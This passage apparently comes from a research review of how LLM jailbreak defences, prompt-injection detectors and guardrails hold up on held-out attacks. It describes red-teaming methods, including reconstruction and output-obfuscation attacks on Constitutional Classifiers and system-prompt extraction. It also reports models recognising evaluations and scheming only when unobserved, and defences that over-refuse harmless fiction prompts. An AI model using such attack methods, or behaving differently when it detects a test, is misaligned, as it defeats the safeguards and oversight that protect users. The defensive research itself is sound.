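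| AutoDAN | 0.564 | 0.457 (−19%) | 0.216 (−62%) |
| PAP | 0.559 | 0.535 (−4%) | 0.270 (−52%) |
| Translation | 0.066 | 0.103 (+56%) | 0.097 (+48%) |
| Average | 0.479 | 0.342 (−28.6%) | 0.272 (−43.2%) |

The two averages, 28.6% and 43.2%, understate the difference between the defenders, because the defender with the 28.6% average trained on PAIR, one of the five attacks, and the other trained on none of them. On the four attacks that neither defender trained on, the PAIR-trained defender lowered the average score by about 9%, and the other lowered it by about 51%. The PAIR-trained defender's transfer ratio is only 0.07.

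The PAIR row allows a second comparison, like the experiments that leave out one image corruption. Training on the discovered attacks lowered the PAIR score by 0.159, which is 30% of the 0.530 reduction from training on PAIR itself. On JailbreakBench, training on the discovered attacks left the refusal rate under PAIR at 11%, and the score fell only because the answers were less specific or convincing.

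It is less clear why the discovered attacks worked so well. Markasserithodi and colleagues argue that their attacker found basic strategies shared by many attack methods. It often converged on fictional framings, which they say also dominate other jailbreaks. If so, the test attacks may have contained text similar to the training attacks despite coming from different algorithms, which would account for some of the 43.2%. The ablation also doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that any sufficiently varied set of attacks would work. Training on a mixture of PAP, TAP and AutoDAN prompts and testing on PAIR would help distinguish the two explanations.

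Robustness to translation got worse on one of the two request sets. The CHASE defender's score rose from 0.040 to 0.115 on JailbreakBench, where its refusal rate fell from 92% to 77%, but the score dropped slightly on BeaverTails. The PAIR-trained defender's score on JailbreakBench rose even more, to 0.124, so the shared training procedure is a more likely cause than the choice of attacks. A score of 0.115 is still low, and the 187.5% increase is almost meaningless because the starting score was so small.

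In JailbreakBench's official tests, plain harmful requests and previously collected PAIR and GCG prompts never succeeded against the CHASE defender, but hand-written prompts succeeded 27.8% of the time. The collected PAIR prompts came from earlier attacks, whereas the PAIR attack in the table could adjust its prompts in response to this defender's refusals. Judging how difficult a test was therefore requires knowing whether the attacker could adapt, as well as which attack was used.

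### What the CHASE defender lost

The defender's MT-Bench score fell from 7.42 to 5.50, a large drop for a model meant for general use, with most of the loss in mathematics, science and the humanities. Markasserithodi and colleagues report no false refusals on 100 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions that also supplied the harmless examples used in training. But the defender complied with only 44.4% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

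A test of needless refusals can thus share a family with training, just as a test of attacks can. On XSTest, the defender answered 96% of harmless questions about public figures' privacy but only 8% of harmless questions set in games or fiction. It had probably learned to treat fictional framing as a sign of harm, which would help it resist role-play attacks but also make it refuse many harmless requests from novelists.

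Two more rounds of training the attacker and defender against each other raised the average reduction in harm from 43.2% to 66.1% and then 76.0%. PAIR remained the most damaging of the five attacks, with scores of 0.218 and 0.278 on the two request sets.

### Earlier attempts at breadth

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected 16,854 adversarial prompts by real users from public chatbot logs and sorted the tactics in them into 5,688 clusters. About 400 PAIR prompts contained only 162 clusters. Larger samples contain more clusters, but the users' prompts also combined more tactics, an average of 6.3 per prompt compared with 4.6 for PAIR.

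The researchers used these tactics to build a training set with four parts: plain and adversarial prompts, each in harmful and harmless versions. The harmless adversarial prompts look like jailbreaks but ask for nothing dangerous. The table shows results for a Llama 2 7B model trained on different parts of this set. The DAN prompts come from another collection, and the last column uses WildTeaming's own harmless adversarial prompts.

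| Safety training | Own attacks | DAN prompts | Transfer ratio | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.0% | 66.0% | | 0.8% |
| All four parts | 1.7% | 14.0% | 0.75 | 1.6% |
| Adversarial, harmful and harmless | 2.5% | 16.0% | 0.73 | 2.8% |
| Harmful, plain and adversarial | 0.2% | 36.7% | 0.41 | 54.4% |
| Adversarial harmful only | 1.0% | 44.3% | 0.31 | 54.8% |

The model that did best against WildTeaming's own attacks was trained only on harmful prompts. It failed on DAN prompts more than twice as often as the model trained on all four parts of the training data. Adding harmless adversarial prompts to the harmful ones cut the success rate of DAN prompts from 44.3% to 16.0%.

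A likely reason is that a model trained only on harmful adversarial prompts can learn to refuse any prompt written in their style. It then refuses the harmful prompts in that style, but also more than half of the harmless ones. Training on harmless prompts in the same style as well makes this shortcut fail, so the model has to learn more about the request itself. The amount of data may explain some of the difference between rows, but probably not the difference between the two middle mixtures, which each use two of the four parts.

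The ratio of 0.75 for the full mixture may still be too optimistic for truly unfamiliar attacks. DAN prompts circulated widely among chatbot users, so the logs probably contained many similar ones. But exposure alone did not prevent failures, since a comparison model whose safety data included DAN prompts still failed on 27.3% of them.

In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) tried to make an automatic attacker more varied. Reinforcement learning normally pushes an attacker towards whatever earns the highest reward, often a single prompt. Lee and colleagues instead used a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which produces each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward, so the attacker keeps generating many moderately successful prompts. They then retrained the attacker on the good prompts it had found.

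An ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker's prompts succeeded 98% of the time against Gemma-2b, the model it had trained against, but never against nine of ten other models. The diverse attacker's prompts succeeded 85% of the time against Gemma-2b and between 23% and 77% of the time against the others.

Lee and colleagues then trained a separate copy of Gemma-2b to refuse each attacker's prompts. The copy trained on the diverse prompts resisted the other reinforcement-learning attackers best, and no other copy could resist the diverse attacker. Both results support training on variety, but the second is more informative because the held-out attacks in the first were rather weak. One attacker produced almost identical prompts, and another had never succeeded against Gemma-2b, even before the safety training.

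### Distributional adversarial training

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* why adversarial training on a fixed set of prompts can leave simple gaps. Developers want a low worst-case loss over all prompts that might produce harm. Training approximates this in two ways, by using a finite sample of those prompts and by searching for the worst small change to each one.

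Most adversarial training improves the search for attacks. This helps near the training prompts, but people can phrase a request in so many ways that a few hundred examples leave large areas uncovered. A request in the past tense or another language may be far from every training prompt, even though its meaning has hardly changed, so a stronger search around those prompts won't necessarily reach it.

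Distributional adversarial training (DAT) enlarges the training sample with a diffusion language model. Unlike an ordinary language model, which learns what answer follows a prompt, a diffusion language model learns prompts and answers together, so it can generate many prompts that fit a given answer. Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 candidates for each of 100 harmful behaviours, kept the 16 most effective for each, and applied continuous adversarial training to these 1,600 prompts.

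They also prove a bound on the remaining gap:

|R_pop − R_gen| ≤ 2Mε

R_pop is the average worst-case loss over real prompts that lead to harmful answers, and R_gen is the same average over the generated prompts. M is the largest absolute value the loss can take, and ε limits the average difference between the real and generated distributions, from 0 for identical to 1 for no overlap. The bound is only useful if ε is small, and nobody knows the real distribution well enough to measure ε. At ε = 1, the bound is 2M, and any two averages of a loss between −M and M already differ by at most that much.

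The table shows attack success rates for Llama 3 8B on 100 requests. BoN tries many random variations of a prompt. In the "plain" column, a request counts as a success if any of 1,000 answers to its unaltered version was harmful.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | BoN | Plain | Diffusion prompts | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 33% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
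| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 1% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts without CAT | 20% | 13% | 88% | 4% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 2% | 32% | 36% |

The headline improvement is in the last column, from 77% for the next-best method to 36% for DAT. Nearly all of it comes from the diffusion prompts, and DAT was trained on prompts from the same kind of generator, though for different requests. This column is therefore a matched test for DAT but a held-out test for CAT.

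On the four attacks absent from DAT's training, the average success rate was 4.5% for DAT and 4.3% for CAT. DAT did better on Qwen2.5 14B, where it averaged 2.0% and CAT averaged 8.5%. MixAT scored 1.8% there, but it had trained on GCG. DAT's gain over CAT on unseen families therefore ranges from about zero to 6.5 points, much less than the headline result.

Judging by the matched column would also lead to choosing the wrong model. Diffusion prompts succeeded least often, 23% of the time, against the model trained on them without CAT, but BoN succeeded against that model 88% of the time. Hu and colleagues sensibly conclude that a defence needs both a broad sample and a good search around each example.

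DAT still fixes a weakness, since diffusion prompts succeed at least 77% of the time against every earlier defence in the table. More variety also helped within this family, as increasing the number of generated prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut their success rate from 54% to 22%, with little change in helpfulness on XSTest. The main comparison doesn't include translated or past-tense prompts, the failures that motivated the method. Testing on them would show whether the generated prompts cover ordinary language more broadly or mainly make the model resistant to one generator.

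### Narrow training that carried over

Some newer defences seem to need much less variety in their training prompts. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) learns to select and rescale a small number of attention heads, the parts of a model that combine information from different words. The paper describes four versions, one trained on plain harmful requests, one on human-written jailbreaks, one on GCG prompts and one on all three.

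The version trained only on plain requests rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% for the version trained on all three. The version trained only on human-written jailbreaks rejected 98.3%, and the one trained only on GCG rejected 97.2%. All four versions refused 10% to 12% of the prompts in a test of needless refusals. In WildTeaming, by comparison, its adversarial prompts still succeeded 57.5% of the time after training on plain requests, both harmful and harmless.

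Adjusting only a few attention heads may make a model less able to learn the surface features of particular attacks. The starting model could also matter, since one that already refuses well may only need that behaviour strengthened in general, whereas WildTeaming began with a model that had almost no refusal training. These results are encouraging but inconclusive, partly because an average over attacks can hide poor robustness to one family.

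*Snare* (2026), a defence aimed at optimised strings, also helped against other attacks. Average success rates fell from 38% to 4% for human-written prompts, from 41% to 8% for an attack based on sentence structure, and from 17% to 6% for PAIR. The proportional fall on PAIR was much larger than R2D2's, although PAIR had a lower success rate to begin with. Training on one family evidently doesn't always produce narrow robustness, and it would be wrong to apply the PAIR-trained defender's ratio of 0.07 to every defence.

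### When a model recognises the test

Researchers can apply the same design to behaviour that no attacker provokes. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme, meaning not to secretly work against their developers' intentions. They trained on one set of situations and tested on a broad held-out set. A further problem with such tests is that a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

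This could distort the result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in none that it recognises as tests. Before training, it recognises 20% of the test situations, so the measured rate of misbehaviour is 8%. If training teaches it to recognise 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 2%, although its behaviour in real use has not changed.

Holding out situations doesn't solve this if the training and test situations look artificial in similar ways. The model could recognize both as tests from the same cues, and the transfer ratio would be close to 1.

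*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways in which behaviour can depend on such cues. A model may have overfitted to regularities in the tests, as R2D2 seems to have done with strange strings, or it may use the cues strategically, behaving differently under evaluation to serve different objectives. The paper argues that the two cannot be distinguished by behaviour within the evaluation. The difference matters because a strategic model might behave well in every test it can recognise as a test.

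*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often remarked that it was being tested. Counting such remarks gives only a partial measure, since a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. The paper also cites an experiment in which altering a model's internal activations made it behave more as it does in ordinary use.

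In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to measure more directly whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. They ran tasks from the institute's own use of a coding assistant through the evaluation software, so that they could compare ordinary tasks with test scenarios in the same environment. They could then ask the model whether each transcript came from an evaluation. Even with more realistic software, a model may still recognise a test from the task itself, because many of the dangers the researchers test for arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do.

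## Detectors of malicious text tested on unseen datasets and attack types

Many developers put a separate detector in front of a language model instead of relying only on the model's own refusals. The detector scores each incoming text, and the application blocks the text if the score is above a threshold. Some detectors are meant to catch harmful requests and jailbreaks. Others are meant to catch prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction for the model in an email, a web page or other material that it processes.

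Detectors are easy to overrate because of how researchers assemble the data. They usually combine many public datasets, each with a recognisable format, such as office emails, short factual questions or long role-play prompts. Many of these datasets contain only malicious text or only harmless text, so a classifier can get nearly every answer right by identifying which dataset a text came from. For example, if every email in training came from a harmless dataset, the classifier can label anything that looks like an email as harmless. Splitting the combined data at random into training and test sets won't reveal the problem, because both sets contain texts from the same datasets.

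### Leaving out a whole dataset

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this matters on 18 datasets with about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The datasets cover harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injection and attempts to extract a secret password. The detectors were linear probes. To build one, Fomin passed each text through a language model, recorded the model's internal activations at the end of the user's message, and used logistic regression to learn a weight for each activation. The detector's score is the weighted sum of the activations.

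The main measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen malicious text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Ordinary five-fold cross-validation splits all the texts at random into five parts, trains on four, tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains on all the datasets except one, tests on that one, and repeats for each dataset, much like the experiments that leave one image corruption out of training. The transfer ratios in the table use 0.5 as the untreated score because an untrained detector would perform at chance on either test.

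| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 0.84 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 0.66 |

Fomin puts the gaps at 8.0 to 16.5 points (the rounded figures for the smallest model give 16.9). The four models look equally good in cross-validation, but the two Qwen models do much worse on unfamiliar datasets. The ratios are higher than most of those for images, but the remaining errors matter a great deal in a filter. With Llama, the chance of ranking a malicious and a harmless text in the wrong order rises from 0.4% to 8.8%.

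Part of the gap may arise because the held-out AUC pools scores from separately trained detectors. If one detector gives higher scores overall than another, its harmless texts can outrank the other's malicious ones, even if each detector ranks its own texts well. The best threshold varied widely across the left-out datasets, so pooling probably contributed to the gap.

Accuracy on individual datasets, which doesn't involve pooling, also fell. Six of the datasets have official test sets, so a Llama detector trained on the same source can be compared with one that was not.

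| Dataset | Contents | Source in training | Source left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | jailbreaks, hijacked instructions, harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | password extraction | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | jailbreaks, role-play, harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | harmless office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | instruction overrides, harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
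| SafeGuard | context manipulation, harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different samples from each dataset, and Deepset's official test has only 116 texts, so its small gap is uncertain. The average gap was still 12.5 points across five datasets with a reasonable mixture of malicious and harmless text, so single-class datasets don't fully explain the gap.

It is also hard to predict which datasets a detector will fail on. When InjecAgent, a dataset of injections placed in the outputs of software tools, was left out of training, the Llama detector caught 98.9% of its attacks and the detector built on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

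A detector tested on an unseen dataset may still have trained on the same type of attack. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests, so a detector that has never seen one has usually trained on the other. When Fomin left out both, accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. The same change shifted accuracy by only about a point for jailbreaks and for injections hidden in other material. Leave-one-dataset-out testing therefore overestimated accuracy on plain harmful requests, because the training data still included similar ones. It also slightly overestimated accuracy on harmless text, because some harmless datasets share exact duplicates.

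### Shortcuts and attempts to remove them

Fomin looked for direct evidence of shortcuts using a sparse autoencoder, which re-expresses a model's activations as a very large number of features, only a few of them active at a time. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. A classifier using these features identified a text's source dataset 96.6% of the time, so the information needed for the shortcut is available.

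The next step was to see which features lose their value when a dataset disappears. If w is a feature's weight in a detector trained on everything, and w₋ᵢ is its weight when dataset i is left out, its retention is

r = min over i of w₋ᵢ / w

A retention near 1 means that the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features for each model, 14 were shortcuts for Llama (28%) and 22 for Gemma (44%). One feature kept only 3% of its weight when the Jayavibhav dataset was missing, although it was much more active on malicious than on harmless text and would have looked like a sensible sign of an attack.

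These percentages depend on the cut-off. A cut-off of 0.3 gives 14%, and 0.7 gives 56%. Retention is also the worst case over all the datasets, so a feature can look like a shortcut because a single refit shifted its weight to a similar feature. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts from the Llama detector, AUC changed by only 0.1 points, presumably because other features carried the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

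Seven standard remedies also failed to close the gap. They included giving small datasets more weight, balancing the attack categories, and training the detector so that its internal features would not reveal which dataset a text came from. Their effects on held-out performance ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7.

The most direct remedy removed the 16 directions in the activations that best identified the datasets, and it caused the largest loss. Accuracy fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent, although it rose by 21.4 points on one set of email injections. Removing random directions had almost no effect. Information about a text's source seems to overlap with information about whether it is malicious, so removing the first also damages the second. All seven remedies used the same texts, so these results don't rule out that more varied training data would help.

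### A fixed threshold on new kinds of attack

AUC measures ranking, but a deployed detector needs a threshold, which its owner usually chooses on familiar data. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested whether such thresholds hold up on other data, using three released detectors, one from ProtectAI and two from Meta. Each detector's threshold allowed about 1% false alarms on ordinary standalone prompts, and Biswas kept it unchanged on other data, including jailbreaks and injections inside documents. The detectors missed between 1% and 97% of attacks, depending on the detector and the type of attack.

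The detectors also gave the attacks they missed a very low estimated probability, p, of being attacks. The average of 1 − p over the missed attacks was always between 0.99 and 1.00. These averages are less alarming than they look, because a missed attack scores below the detection threshold by definition. A very low threshold therefore guarantees an average close to 1.

The paper's more useful finding is that a detector can look well calibrated overall while being badly calibrated on attacks. On a test of injected scams and misinformation, one Meta detector had an average calibration error of only 0.06, but its error on the attacks alone was 0.91. The detector gave almost everything a low score, which kept its average error small because the test contained 778 harmless documents and only 60 attacks.

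### Spam filters and classes of alteration

Text-message spam filters allow a cleaner comparison between classes of attack, because the same message can be altered in several ways. In *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS*, Salman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained spam classifiers on altered messages and tested them on alterations left out of training. Some alterations were visible, such as misspellings and changed words. Others changed the character encoding and were practically invisible to a reader, such as letters replaced by look-alikes from another alphabet.

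Robustness carried over almost completely within a class, with gaps of at most 2.3 points, but the gap on look-alike characters was 19.8 points. This is probably because a classifier receives character codes rather than shapes, so a look-alike letter that a reader would miss may be a larger change to the classifier than a misspelling the reader would notice. Perturbation families for text therefore need to reflect what the model receives. Similarly, distance between a network's features predicted errors on image corruptions better than appearance did.

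These are raw gaps, so some of the 19.8 points may reflect an attack that is harder for any filter. A design flaw could also have made the gaps too small. Salman and colleagues made their adversarial training examples from a tenth of the spam in the test set, so the classifiers had already seen some of the test messages in altered form, which could have raised their scores on every kind of attack, including those left out of training.

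The same study found that spam filters performed worse on a different dataset even without any attack. Papers often report spam filters that catch more than 99% of spam. Salman and colleagues ran 11 downloadable models on their own collection, and seven were more than 80% accurate. Those seven missed between 9.4% and 31.8% of the spam. Some models may have trained on older public datasets in the collection, so these results may overstate how well the models work on unseen data.

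The proposed remedy combines classifiers that split text into pieces in different ways and flags a message if any of them does. This improved robustness to visible and invisible alterations, but the versions that caught the most spam also raised more false alarms. False alarms may be acceptable for advertising but not for messages from a bank.

### Guardrail models on newly written prompts

A developer can test a detector that someone else has trained by writing new prompts, since it is too late to leave a dataset out of the training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guardrail models, which are language models trained to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8%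 on the new ones.

The number of harmless prompts skews that comparison, because the public set has about 500 and the new set has only 10. A guardrail that lets nearly everything through therefore scores well on the public set and badly on the new one, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. The last two columns of the table correct for this using my estimates from the published totals, which assume that each model did as well on the 10 new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general.

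| Guardrail | All public prompts | All new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 85% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 33% | 25% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 48% |

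The three best guardrails still lose about 40 to 60 points, so their drop is real. But LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap shrinks from 26 points to about 3. It was a weak detector on both sets, and its apparent failure to generalize came almost entirely from the mixture of prompts.

Young recommends judging guardrails mainly by how small this gap is, and names Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as the best generalizer. I don't think the gap can serve as the main criterion, because a detector that flagged texts at random would have no gap. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly blocked about a quarter of the harmless ones. Even after its large drop, Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B caught nearly as many of the new harmful prompts (44% against 48%) and wrongly blocked far fewer harmless ones.

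Why the good guardrails did so much worse is less clear. Their developers may have trained them on the public prompts, but Young warns that the results can't prove this. The new prompts also differ in style, presenting requests as business or research tasks, and their writers may have favoured styles they expected to succeed. Some of the labels are debatable too. One of the new prompts printed in the paper is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering, and many people would want a filter to let it through.

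### False alarms on unfamiliar harmless text

A detector can also wrongly flag new harmless text, especially text that discusses security and so shares vocabulary with attacks. Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, trained prompt-injection detectors and tested them on two sets of harmless prompts of this kind. They wrote one set of 600 and took the other 872 from public chat and instruction collections, choosing prompts about security, system prompts and similar topics.

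On an ordinary test, Shire and Kim's best detector, based on the language model DeBERTa, had an F1 score of 0.988. F1 combines recall (the share of attacks caught) with precision (the share of alarms that are correct), and a perfect score is 1. But the detector flagged 48.1% of the written security prompts and 31.4% of the collected ones as attacks. Shire and Kim then added 419 harmless security prompts to the training data for this detector and for one based on DistilBERT, a smaller model. The table shows false-alarm rates.

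| Detector | Written prompts, before | Written prompts, after | Collected prompts, before | Collected prompts, after | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% | 0.1% | 31.4% | 31.0% | 0.01 |
| DistilBERT | 48.4% | 1.2% | 46.1% | 39.0% | 0.15 |

The extra training almost eliminated false alarms on the prompts most like the added ones but did little for the others. DistilBERT's seven-point improvement on collected prompts could easily be chance variation between training runs. Using 100, 200 or 300 extra prompts instead of 419 made no clear difference. Shire and Kim added only a narrow set of examples and didn't try prompts from public collections, so it's unclear whether a broader set would work. The CHASE defender in the previous section similarly made no false refusals on one familiar set of harmless prompts but many on another.

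For the detectors they trained, every threshold that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher still produced false alarms on well over 10% of the collected prompts. ProtectAI's released detector flagged only 8.3% of those prompts at its default setting, but it also missed 14% of the attacks in the ordinary test. Ordinary users mostly write about topics other than those in the collected prompts, so these rates don't predict how often a deployed detector would raise a false alarm.

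When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most alarms wrong. Using the DeBERTa detector's much lower false-alarm rate on ordinary text, Shire and Kim calculate that only 7% of its alarms would be correct if one prompt in a thousand were an attack.

Their benchmark also includes a test on disguised attacks, of which the DeBERTa detector caught 98.7%. The paper acknowledges that the same kinds of disguise appear in the training data, so this is a matched test. The spam study is a reason not to expect the same result on a kind of disguise absent from that data.

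### A detector that did carry over

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest contrary result. Some attackers try to extract a language model's system prompt, the hidden instructions a developer gives it, through a series of queries. The researchers trained their detector, AdvGuard, on three families of extraction attack and tested it on a fourth, holding out each family in turn. Average recall on the unseen family was 99.98%, with no false alarms.

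The four families produce their queries by different mechanisms. One paraphrases, one optimizes queries against substitute models, one trains an attacking agent by reinforcement learning, and one mutates existing prompts. This would be an excellent held-out test if mechanism alone defined a family.

But the part of AdvGuard that Nayan and colleagues tested this way doesn't read the queries directly. It works as follows:

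1. An embedding model turns each query in a session into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. AdvGuard links the query to the most similar earlier one if the two are similar enough, which gradually builds a graph of related queries.
3. A small neural network classifies the graph using only the strengths of the links and the way they connect.

All four attack families send many related queries, so they probably leave similar traces in such a graph even when their wording differs. For this classifier, the held-out family is therefore more like the training families than like a new kind of attack. The paper's explanation also suggests this, since it attributes the detector's success to repeated meaning and coordinated rewording across a session.

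The result still has value. If an attack can't work without repeated, related queries, a detector that looks for that pattern should still work however the queries are worded. The pattern is a better basis for detection than wording, which changes from one attack to the next. However, some extraction attacks need only one query, and AdvGuard handles those with a separate classifier that reads the text. Nayan and colleagues don't report a leave-one-family-out test of that classifier. Used alone on attacks mixed with ordinary conversations, it caught 69% of the attacks.

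The false-alarm rate of zero is also specific to this test. Harmless conversations contain related queries too, such as requests for several revisions of the same letter. With realistic conversations mixed in, the complete system raised false alarms on 1.3% to 3.4% of harmless queries. In a test on jailbreaks, which have a different goal, the false-alarm rate was 10.1% and recall was 93.7%.

### Responding after the first example

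Another approach is to assume that some new attacks will get through and try to block them quickly afterwards. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested this for jailbreaks. After a developer observes a jailbreak, a language model writes many similar ones, which the developer uses to update the defence. This is much like the continual training of image classifiers.

The study compared five such defences on new examples of the jailbreak strategies already observed and on a set of less similar jailbreaks. The best defence retrained a classifier that screens incoming prompts. Given one example of each strategy, it reduced the attack success rate by a factor of more than 240 on the similar jailbreaks and more than 15 on the less similar ones.

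How well the defence transferred depends on the measure used. A factor of 240 means the defence stopped 99.6% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and a factor of 15 means it stopped 93.3%. If both sets of attacks were equally successful to begin with, the transfer ratio would be about 0.94, which is excellent, but about sixteen times as many of the less similar attacks would still get through. That difference matters more than the ratio if one success is enough to cause serious harm.

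Some of the same researchers later worked on Constitutional Classifiers, filters that Anthropic introduced in 2025 and followed with a more efficient version in 2026. Much of the evidence for these filters comes from people trying to break them, including in public challenges. Fomin distinguishes this evidence from tests that leave out a dataset, which measure performance on a fixed change in the data, whereas these filters have to withstand attackers who respond to the defence.

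## Open-ended red teaming of safety-trained models

In open-ended red teaming, people attack an existing defence and change their approach whenever an attack fails. The developer therefore can't have trained on the exact test, but may have trained on the same families of attacks, because attackers often start from well-known techniques.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to defeat twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. A low attack success rate on a fixed set of prompts is therefore weak evidence that a defence will withstand attackers who study it. Red teaming gives better evidence. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failure shows only that these attackers did not find one in the time they had. Readers can learn little from the result without knowing who the attackers were, how long they tried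 and what counted as success.

### Constitutional Classifiers on generated prompts

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case, because the company tested them on generated prompts and paid people to break them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two filters around a language model. One checks the user's prompt, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. A language model generated the filters' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. To add variety, the researchers translated and paraphrased these examples, rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model generate further attacks.

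Anthropic's researchers then generated jailbreaks aimed at ten forbidden questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's public summary, reports 10,000 prompts. The jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them.

Some of the test's alterations also appeared in training, so Sharma and colleagues built a subset of 5,681 attempts from alterations that did not. They chose the blocking thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks in their test data, within limits on false alarms, so the headline result is not strictly a result on held-out attacks, although their paper presents it as one. The effect is probably small, since they set only two thresholds.

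### The paid and public challenges

Both challenges asked people to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a domain.

| | Generated prompts | Paid bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter's subject | chemical weapons | chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | chemical weapons |
| Attackers | none (fixed prompts) | 183 active participants, by invitation | 339 people |
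| Effort | | about 4,700 hours | about 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| What counted as an answer | at least a quarter of the topics in an unprotected model's answer | at least half of an unprotected model's score | enough details in common with an unprotected model's answer |
| Universal jailbreaks | none | none | one, plus a borderline case |

The test with generated prompts did not reveal the universal jailbreak, since no single alteration worked on all ten questions. People found one within a week. Nobody passed all eight levels of the demo in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic would have reported that nobody had broken the system if the demo had ended on the fifth day.

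The bounty's better result is poor evidence about a filter that people could use. Its filters were an early prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, far too much for a usable product. The version in the generated test raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, so the two challenges tested very different trade-offs.

In some ways, the challenges were easier than a real attack. Demo participants had an automatic grader to check their answers, while a real attacker would have to find out whether the instructions worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged during the demo, whereas it could update a deployed system after noticing an attack. Bounty participants knew how the system was built and could resubmit once after feedback.

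Sharma and colleagues also replayed a tenth of the bounty prompts against other versions of the system. The attack success rate was about 16% for a model with no safety training, 14% for the ordinary safety-trained model, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 16% is low for a model with no safeguards. Sharma and colleagues think this is because attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the filters, so many prompts no longer asked for anything harmful. Most of the attacks failed even without the classifiers, so the 0.5% success rate does not mean that the classifiers stopped 99.5% of them.

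### What changed in the 2026 system

Further testing found two kinds of attack that the original filters handled badly, which *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls reconstruction and output obfuscation. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through harmless-looking material and has the model put them back together. In output obfuscation, the model answers in disguised terms that look innocent to anyone who hasn't read the prompt. Both exploit the fact that each classifier saw only part of the exchange.

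The remedy was to give one classifier the prompt and answer together. Cunningham and colleagues used their standard input classifier, with no special training for this task. The wider input therefore improved the defence without adding the new attacks to the training data.

They later added a classifier that uses less compute in front of the main one, so that only suspicious exchanges reach the main classifier. In the production version, the first classifier is a linear probe on the protected model's activations. The table compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

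| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Rate per thousand queries | Attacks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 4 |
| Single classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 1 |
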